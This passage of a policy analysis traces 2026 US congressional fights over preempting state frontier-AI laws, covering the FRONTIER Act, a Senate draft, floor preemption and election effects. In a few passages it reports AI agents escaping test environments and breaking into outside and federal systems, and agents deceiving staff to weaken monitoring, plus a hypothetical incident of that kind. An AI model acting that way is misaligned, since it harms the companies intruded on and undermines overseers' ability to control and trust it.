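The sponsors also risked losing Republican support. Some conservatives might reject the draft because it limited the states, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House wanted preemption but had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies, as Axios noted in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so it might object to the draft's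 rules for companies.

Industry was divided too. The Washington Examiner reported that many companies favored preemption to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* listed opposition from some in industry among the reasons many observers did not expect the draft to pass the House. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, repeated the warning about falling behind China.

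### The FRONTIER Act: a narrower ban with no expiry date

On July 23, the same six members introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that comments from researchers and advocates had produced a more targeted bill. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass.

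The new bill divided developers into tiers, with each tier also owing the duties of those below it:

- Any frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also publish a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan, and register with the Commerce Department.
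- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have a licensed organization assess at least twice a year whether the plan is adequate.

The bill also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the state frontier laws could hardly match. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way, which would make it harder to repeat what had happened to Fable 5.

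Section 9(a) of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) limits its ban on state laws to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents to governments. The ban in the June draft had covered all AI development.

Under subsection (b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of these subjects. The bill does not define "new", which could have at least two meanings. If it refers to laws passed after the federal act, California could keep enforcing SB 53. If it refers to duties that go beyond the federal ones, a state could perhaps enforce rules that repeat the federal requirements, but not stricter ones.

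The sponsors seem to have intended to displace the existing laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The word "enforce" also fits a ban that covers existing laws. But a summary is not part of the statute, and a state's lawyers would ask why Congress had written "new" if it meant all such obligations, an objection the sponsors could have avoided by deleting that word.

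Subsection (c) protects four groups of state laws. States may keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and they may govern their own purchase and use of AI. They may regulate the businesses and people who use AI, but may not impose duties on developers over the training, testing or release of models. They may also pass laws to protect minors from harms caused by AI, including rules on self-harm, sexual content, age checks and parental controls. The exception for minors does not include the limit on developer duties, so a state could apparently require a company to train its chatbot differently to protect children. This answers one of the main objections to the June draft.

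The later text omits the June draft's explicit protection for common law remedies. Its subsection (b) covers any "other requirement", wording that can also bar injury suits. The exception for generally applicable laws would probably protect an ordinary injury suit, but a company would have more grounds to argue that the suit is barred than under the June draft.

Subsection (d) defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one. The ban therefore protects more companies than the bill regulates. Suppose a company trains a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years. It would be above New York's $500 million threshold, but not "large" under the federal bill. It would have to give the federal government incident reports and a report on each model, but it would not have to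 publish a safety plan or undergo an audit. New York might be unable to require a safety plan under its own law. The Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

The incident category is the widest of the three because it includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not require a catastrophic risk. If a state required chatbot companies to report serious incidents involving adults, a company that trains its own model could argue that Section 9(b) bars the rule, but a company that only runs a chatbot on someone else's model could not.

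Section 9 drops the three-year limit from the June discussion draft, so the ban would last until Congress changed it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), published on September 17, still described that limit as part of the package. The sponsors had moved much closer to Bullock's one-to-one exchange on subject matter, but removing the time limit makes his worry about locking in the rules of 2026 more serious for the subjects the ban covers.

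### The two clauses applied to five state laws

The table shows the likely effect of each clause, though no court has interpreted either one. The entries for the frontier laws under Section 9(b) are based on the assumption that "new" does not exempt laws already passed.

| State law | June draft, Section 121 | FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Blocks the safety-plan rules for three years. The state could argue that reports of incidents after release survive. | Blocks the rules on safety plans and incident reports, with no end date. Whistleblower protection survives. |
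| California AB 2013 | Blocks it for three years, according to Trahan's office. | Probably leaves it in force, because summaries of training data are not mainly about catastrophic risk. |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53. | Blocks the rules on safety plans and incident reports. Filings about who owns a developer may survive. |
| Illinois SB 315 | Blocks the safety-plan rules and probably the audits for three years. | Blocks the rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. Whistleblower protection survives. |
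| A chatbot law for minors | Uncertain. It is safer if it governs how companies offer the product, and at risk if they must retrain the model to comply. | Leaves it in force under the exception for minors. |

AB 2013 would have benefited most from the change. It imposes duties on developers, so it would not qualify for the exception for laws on AI use, but it would not need an exception if its subject is outside the ban. A developer could still argue that the ban covers AB 2013 because information about training data helps people assess catastrophic risks.

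### Where the bills stood in mid-September

The June draft also dealt with research funding, schools, workers and cybersecurity, so as a single bill it might have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan divided it into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. By September 17, according to Saxena, none had reached the House floor.

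The FRONTIER Act, which contained the limits on state AI laws, was not among the approved bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House had referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts in that committee's jurisdiction. It had not yet had a hearing. The Science Committee's approvals are therefore weak evidence of whether the House would accept such limits.

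Obernolte told a broadband conference on September 17 that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the separate bills could be combined again in time for a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the same event that large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits, and that Congress should pass Obernolte's legislation. On September 16, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a scheduled recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

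## The Senate draft of September 2026

While Obernolte and Trahan waited for a hearing in the House, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own frontier AI bill. On September 10, the news site Semafor reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Reuters described the bill's main terms on September 11 and reported more details on September 14. By September 29 the talks had stalled.

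Part of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing some of their AI laws. Republican leaders had worked without Democrats in November 2025, when Steve Scalise tried to put a ban in the defense bill. This time a Democrat was negotiating the text, and the bill would also have put new federal duties on AI companies. The senators published no draft in September, so the only information about the bill's effect on the states comes from a few congressional aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters anonymously.

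### Why the talks sped up

The senators were revising the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Cruz had planned to hold a markup, a committee session for amending and voting on a bill, before the August recess. He called it off to focus on child safety legislation, Stan reported. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the final countdown* reports that the negotiators had not yet settled several main issues, including mandatory safety testing and government oversight.

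Cruz postponed the markup even though AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and got into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

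In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. A day later, Anthropic reported its fourth case of a model reaching outside systems during a security test, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

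People familiar with the Senate talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). That can't be the whole explanation, since Cruz had planned a markup weeks before Coxon resigned. The resignation more likely revived talks that had slowed over the summer.

Companies were also asking for legislation. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote the same day that the company was lobbying for mandatory national requirements and would support state laws that strengthened AI safety. In 2025, OpenAI had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules.

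On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down in making models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. Thune spoke with Klobuchar that night about how to move their bill forward, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On Monday, shares of AI-related companies fell worldwide.

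### The reported terms

The table summarizes two Reuters reports, one from September 11 that CNA carried and one from September 14 that Business Standard carried as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The bill would have applied to the most capable models, and every term was still under negotiation.

| Reported term | Who described it to Reuters | What remained open |
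|---|---|---|
| Developers would have a "duty of care" and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". | Two Senate aides described the duty, and a Senate aide described the goal. | What counts as a catastrophic risk |
| The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. | A Senate aide and a person familiar with the talks described the power. A Senate aide and a lobbyist described the courts' role. | How much power the government would have |
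| The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. | A Senate aide and a lobbyist | What counts as "reasonable" |
| States could not enforce "their own laws governing certain risks" from AI models. | Two Senate aides on September 11, and a Senate aide and another lobbyist on September 14 | Which risks, and therefore which laws |

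The draft was in some respects stricter than the state laws it would have displaced. Under a duty of care, a company could follow exactly the safety plan it publishes under California's SB 53 and still break the federal law if the plan was careless. Politico also reported, according to WLRN, that drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause. None of these reports identified who could sue a company. If only the commerce secretary could, enforcement would depend on how much the administration of the day wanted it.

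Reuters' description of the power to block a release is unclear about whether the government would first have had to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous. If so, the company could have released the model unless the judge agreed. If the government could have acted first, the model would have stayed off the market while the company sued.

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems. It objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, presumably a standing ability to stop a company's conduct by court order.

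The dispute over disclosure also affects the states, because the public would lose access to safety plans it can read today if the federal bill displaced state publication rules and let companies report only to the Commerce Department. Anthropic had supported successively stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, so it may have wanted to keep their publication requirements. But Punchbowl's sources did not describe preemption as one of the company's objections.

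### Which state laws the clause would have displaced

The Senate clause was much narrower than the House's ten-year moratorium of 2025, which would have covered almost all state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. The clause covered only state laws on certain risks, and the bill would have put federal duties on developers, so it resembled ceiling preemption. But Reuters' sources mentioned no end date, so the clause might have lasted much longer than ten years.

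The Senate draft seems to sort state laws by the risk they address, whereas the FRONTIER Act in the House sorts them by the kind of duty they impose, such as disclosure or audits. The Senate draft would probably block a state law requiring developers to include a shutdown mechanism in any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The House bill might not, because such a law doesn't require disclosure, audits or incident reports.

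The laws most clearly at risk were SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, because all three deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Early in September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed another frontier-model law, SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new models. The Senate clause would probably have blocked those assessments, at least where they concerned weapons, if the state made them compulsory.

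Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting the audits it covers. AB 1405 has a better chance of surviving the Senate draft because it regulates auditors rather than developers and is not tied to one kind of risk.

The draft would probably have left most other state AI laws in force. Colorado's law on automated decisions does not concern weapons or mass casualties, and neither do several laws that Newsom signed in September, which Lau and colleagues describe. Adam's Law requires companies that run companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child safety audits. The No Robo Bosses Act forbids employers to leave decisions on discipline and firing to AI alone. The 2025 House ban would have stopped California from enforcing either law.

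Beyond these fairly clear cases, the effect depends on what the senators meant by "certain risks". One of the aides gave Reuters a few examples, including someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Cruz wrote on X that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The House draft of June 2026 used a longer list. Broadband Breakfast reported that it covered models that help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, or act harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

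If the senators had used only Cruz's two examples, states could have kept regulating AI agents that break into other companies' systems. But the federal duty of care might not have covered those agents, which were a large part of why Congress was discussing a bill. With the longer list, the federal duty would have covered rogue agents, but the three frontier laws would have lost most of their content.

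A short list would also have raised a practical problem, because a developer normally writes one safety plan for all of a model's severe risks. If federal law took over the part about biological weapons, a court would have to decide whether California could still enforce the rest.

Several other questions could not be answered without the text:

- **Existing laws.** The word "enforcing" suggests that the clause covered laws already in force, but the FRONTIER Act shows how a single extra word such as "new" can put that in doubt.
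- **Injury suits.** A judge could treat a family's lawsuit over a disaster as the enforcement of state law. Whether the bill protected such suits is unknown.
- **Generally applicable laws.** Florida was already suing OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and in September it sought to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Without a savings clause for ordinary consumer protection law, OpenAI could have argued that the federal bill blocked part of that effort.
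- **Enforcement by states.** The House sponsors let state attorneys general sue under their June draft's audit rules. Reuters did not report whether the senators would give states any comparable role.

The Senate aides' anonymous descriptions may also leave out much of what the clause's wording covers, even if they state its purpose accurately. In May 2026, people familiar with the House talks described a plan to override "a specific set of state laws" on the most advanced developers, like those in California and New York, according to Simple News Channel's *House talks look at blocking some state AI laws* (2026), which appears to repost a Politico article. But the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published a few weeks later would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models of any size.

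### Divisions in both parties

Klobuchar's part in the talks distinguished this attempt from the 2025 bans, but it does not show that she had accepted the preemption clause. In a statement to Reuters that did not mention state laws, she said she was working toward an agreement on "the greatest risks posed by AI models". The agreement would require developers to let government experts verify and test their models.

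She did not speak for all Senate Democrats either. On September 9, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns on X about the talks, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Gold wrote that the disagreements were about how far the legislation should go, while Stan wrote that they were about who would run the safety tests. In October, Cantwell released her own framework, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

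House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York said on September 14 that the situation required "decisive congressional action immediately". But Democrats also had a reason to wait. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, a report from National Public Radio, said they expected to control one or both chambers from January. Because they expected to write the bill themselves in a few months, they had less reason to give up state laws now in exchange for Republican votes.

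Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to let the companies decide whether to slow AI development. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said on September 15, adding that the country could not have "a moratorium on the development of AI" because it would lose its lead over China. He meant a pause in building AI, not the moratorium on state AI laws that the House had passed the year before. Two days earlier, he had said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

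Trump was the larger obstacle. On September 14, he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and said the government already had adequate authority to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. If so, he would also have been turning down preemption. He had been asking Congress for a single federal standard since November 2025, and Thune and Cruz were now offering one for the issues covered by the frontier laws, but with duties that he did not want. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which looked out of reach while three senators still disagreed on the bill.

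Thune politely disagreed with the president, telling reporters the same day that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's position in the AI race. Josh Hawley of Missouri went further and called for mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast the only vote for the 2025 ban, wanted the industry to propose rules it could work under, perhaps with a certification system. He thought state legislatures would probably be "instructed by what we're doing here".

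Republicans also remained divided over the broad bans on state AI laws that Scalise and other House leaders favored. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, had predicted in March that preemption would be "one of the most difficult things that we navigate", although she thought companies could not survive under fifty different frameworks. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, told National Public Radio that Texas, Florida and Utah had been leading the effort to hold AI companies accountable while Congress did little.

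Marsha Blackburn was promoting her own package and had gone to the White House over the summer to discuss it. She was also running for governor of Tennessee. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* pointed out that, if she won, she might back the kind of state bills she was trying to limit in Congress.

The senators' bill could therefore lose votes from Republicans who did not want new federal rules for AI companies and from Republicans who did not want to weaken state rules. Limiting the preemption clause to catastrophic risks probably helped with those who wanted to protect state rules, since the child safety laws that mattered most to Republican governors would have survived. But it did not address the objection to new federal rules.

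### Two safety bills blocked on the Senate floor

In September, two senators tried to pass other AI safety bills by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. A Republican objected each time.

John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican, made the first attempt on September 16, when he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to build in a "kill switch" and let them decide when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence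 risks* (Anews, 2026) gives Paul's reasons as the bill's breadth and the lack of knowledge behind it, and does not include state laws among them.

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main terms:

- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
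- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible". Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies preparing for some of the largest stock offerings in history would really regulate themselves at the expense of profit.

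Cruz objected, this time partly over preemption. He argued that federal standards for advanced AI "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He also said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that Congress should not legislate hastily or "in a closed manner". Reuters had reported that his own draft included court review, which matches his point about judges, so he was probably defending the terms of that draft generally.

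It is hard to tell how much the state laws influenced Cruz's decision, but he had a tactical reason to object on that ground alone. Democrats wanted federal safety rules, and Cruz wanted limits on the states. If the Senate had passed Warner's rules separately, he would have had less to offer Democrats in return for preemption.

Cruz could have stopped Warner's bill even if the other 99 senators had supported it, so neither objection shows how the Senate would have voted. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

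### The standstill and the White House accord

When Reuters first reported on the draft, the House had one week of work left before the November 3 elections, and the Senate had three weeks. Even if the three senators had agreed at once, the House would probably have left before it could vote on their bill.

On the morning of September 29, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill and that any markup by Cruz's Commerce Committee would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. He said the delay frustrated him. On the Senate floor later that day, he said he was still working on the bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

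The reports from September describe disagreements over how strict the federal rules should be and who would carry out the tests. None of them attributes the standstill to the preemption clause. Preemption had been the main objection to the bans of 2025, but on the public evidence it did not stop this attempt. It could still have been a problem in private, or have become one once the senators settled the rest.

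Meanwhile, the incidents continued. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and disclosed that weekend that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies. On September 28, it cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

The White House answered with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump had lunch with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other executives. Later that day, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier AI. According to a summary by Lau and colleagues, the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

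Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all*. He told reporters that the executives widely agreed on self-regulation and added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Johnson, who had attended the lunch, praised the industry's principles but committed Congress only to deliberating further.

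The accord overlaps with the state frontier laws, especially Illinois's audit requirement, but a company that breaks a promise in it faces no stated penalty. It has no effect on the states, since a voluntary agreement between a president and six companies is not federal law. The frontier developers that signed it still had to comply with SB 53. The signers wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, it will have to decide again whether states may require more.

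## The election and the turn to a federal minimum, October to December 2026

The Senate talks had stalled, and the next two proposals came from outside them. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an outline of rules for frontier AI that did not address the differences between state laws. On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had written a bill and was showing it to a small number of congressional offices. The bill would override some state laws.

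### Two proposals in October

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, faulted Cantwell's outline for not addressing the state laws. Without a preemption clause, a federal law displaces only the state laws that conflict with it. Under a bill based on the outline, California and New York could therefore probably have kept enforcing their frontier laws, and developers would have had federal duties as well.

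The Anthropic draft, as summarized in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), would have outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. It would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, the same three subjects the FRONTIER Act covered when Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July. The laws the draft would displace include California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025.

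Anthropic's draft offered less federal power in return than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model by order. The draft would have required the department to ask a federal court, and only when a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster had to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and it had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July would probably not have met that test, because nobody reported damage near that scale.

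AI safety advocates sharply criticized the draft. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it could make dangerous models harder to suspend than under current law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would update its preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

### What the election changed

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

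The routes that Republican leaders tried in 2025 depended on controlling Congress. The majority writes the budget resolution required for reconciliation, and its leaders decide what the House votes on and have the most say over what goes into a must-pass bill. From January, Republicans could force a House vote against the Democratic leaders' wishes only with a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures, including more than 40 from Democrats. In the Senate they would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes, up from seven in 2025. A Republican-written ban like the one of 2025 therefore has almost no chance of passing in the next two years.

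Republicans will still be able to block Democratic bills. Democrats need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats. Trump has asked for a single national standard since November 2025, and he or Senate Republicans could demand limits on state laws in exchange for accepting any federal safety rules. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes opportunities for bills that both parties support but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

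Not all Democrats reject preemption. On November 18, House Democrats elected Ted Lieu of California as chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. In December 2025, Lieu had said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he would now reject a bill that stopped states from going beyond federal standards. He is drafting a bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, audits and disclosure. In the Senate, Cantwell is next in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which Cruz has led.

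It is less clear which committees will write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland had backed a joint committee on AI, but on December 1 Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of electing Van Hollen. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

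In the states, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress. If they do, companies will have more state laws to follow just as the congressional majority most willing to override those laws loses power.

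Voters' views on preemption itself are harder to judge. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. A voter worried about a data center's power use may have no opinion on whether California or Congress should regulate AI models.

### The defense bill a year later

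Republicans still controlled both chambers until January, and Congress was again finishing a defense bill, this time for fiscal year 2027. The AI measures that members tried to attach to it concerned exports of chips. Lau and colleagues name four bills whose provisions were circulating as possible additions:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act
- the Chip Security Act
- the MATCH Act
- the BLADE Act

The latest text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar companies from selling their most advanced chips to Chinese customers or giving those customers remote access to them. Both Jeffries and Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The preemption language never had that kind of bipartisan support in 2025.

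Their account of the defense bill includes no text to override state AI laws. Someone may still have proposed it, since Republican leaders circulated such language for weeks in 2025 without publishing it. But Scalise and Trump promoted that attempt openly, and a new one would have been even harder to pass because at least seven Senate Democrats would have had to agree to override state laws a month before their party took control of the chamber.

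### From a ban to a floor

On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text had not appeared ten days later.

The revised version replaces the ban on new state duties in Section 9(b) of the July bill with floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. The federal rules would also apply in states that have no such law.

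The revision matters most for companies that the federal bill regulates lightly. The July bill did not require a developer with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in AI spending to publish a safety plan, and might have stopped New York from requiring one. Under a federal minimum, New York could require the plan, since requiring one is clearly more protective than not requiring one.

The revision also addresses much of what Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticized in July. Brad Carson, the group's president, pointed out that the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while the federal market in safety audits would take years to set up. According to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the July bill gave the government 180 days just to write the licensing rules for auditors, and states could not have required their own audits in the meantime. Carson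 also objected that the ban had no end date. Under a federal minimum, states could keep stricter audit rules while the federal system starts up, and the lack of an end date would matter less because they could always go further. He had also warned that loose drafting might extend the ban to state laws on harm to patients and consumers, and nobody can rule that out until Trahan publishes the new text.

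Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to create better AI with little human involvement.

Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill. Politico reported in November that Trahan might go ahead without him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December that the two were still talking. Neither account gives his reasons, but preemption is a likely one. He had wanted to preempt state laws since 2025, and a federal minimum would do little of that and leave his own state, California, free to keep adding rules.

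In June, Trahan needed Republican partners to have any chance in the Republican-controlled House. From January she will not need them there, though a bill with no Republican support would probably fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

On December 1, three people who had spent the year arguing about preemption debated it at a conference in Washington. One was Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that estimates preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted one consistent standard that companies could follow in all 50 states, which a federal minimum does not guarantee because any state can add to it.

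Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, suggested that Congress identify the strongest protections in state law and match them. Courts could then settle any remaining clashes through ordinary conflict preemption. States would have less reason to pass stricter rules, and companies might get something close to a uniform standard without a federal limit on how strict state laws could be. That uniformity would last only until a state found a new risk the federal law had missed, and Butler would want the state to act on it.

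Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill had stalled after the White House opposed it, wanted states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division is hard to reconcile with his bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. He plans to bring the bill back. A federal minimum would let Congress set national rules on catastrophic risk without stopping Utah from adding its own.

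Fiefia also criticized a three-year ban on state rules, telling the audience that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The ban comes from the June discussion draft, though Keith places it in the FRONTIER Act.

A floor would protect state laws from federal law, but it would not protect state bills from political pressure, such as the White House's memo against Fiefia's bill in Utah. Fiefia's position in Utah is at least stronger now. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

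### One incident and several deadlines

Suppose a developer finds out on Monday, March 1, 2027 that one of its models has deceived staff to get around the company's controls. OpenAI reported something similar in October 2026, when agents working on internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems. Assume the incident is serious enough to count under every law involved, and Congress has already passed the FRONTIER Act with the reporting deadline from the July bill.

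| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours | Thursday, March 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Thursday, March 4 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Tuesday, March 16 |
| California's SB 53, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Tuesday, March 2 |

California's ordinary reporting deadline is weaker than the federal one and would seem to be preempted, while its emergency deadline is stricter and would seem to survive. A court would have to decide whether to compare the two deadlines separately or judge California's reporting rule as a whole. The revised bill may also change the federal deadline, since Trahan plans to expand incident reporting.

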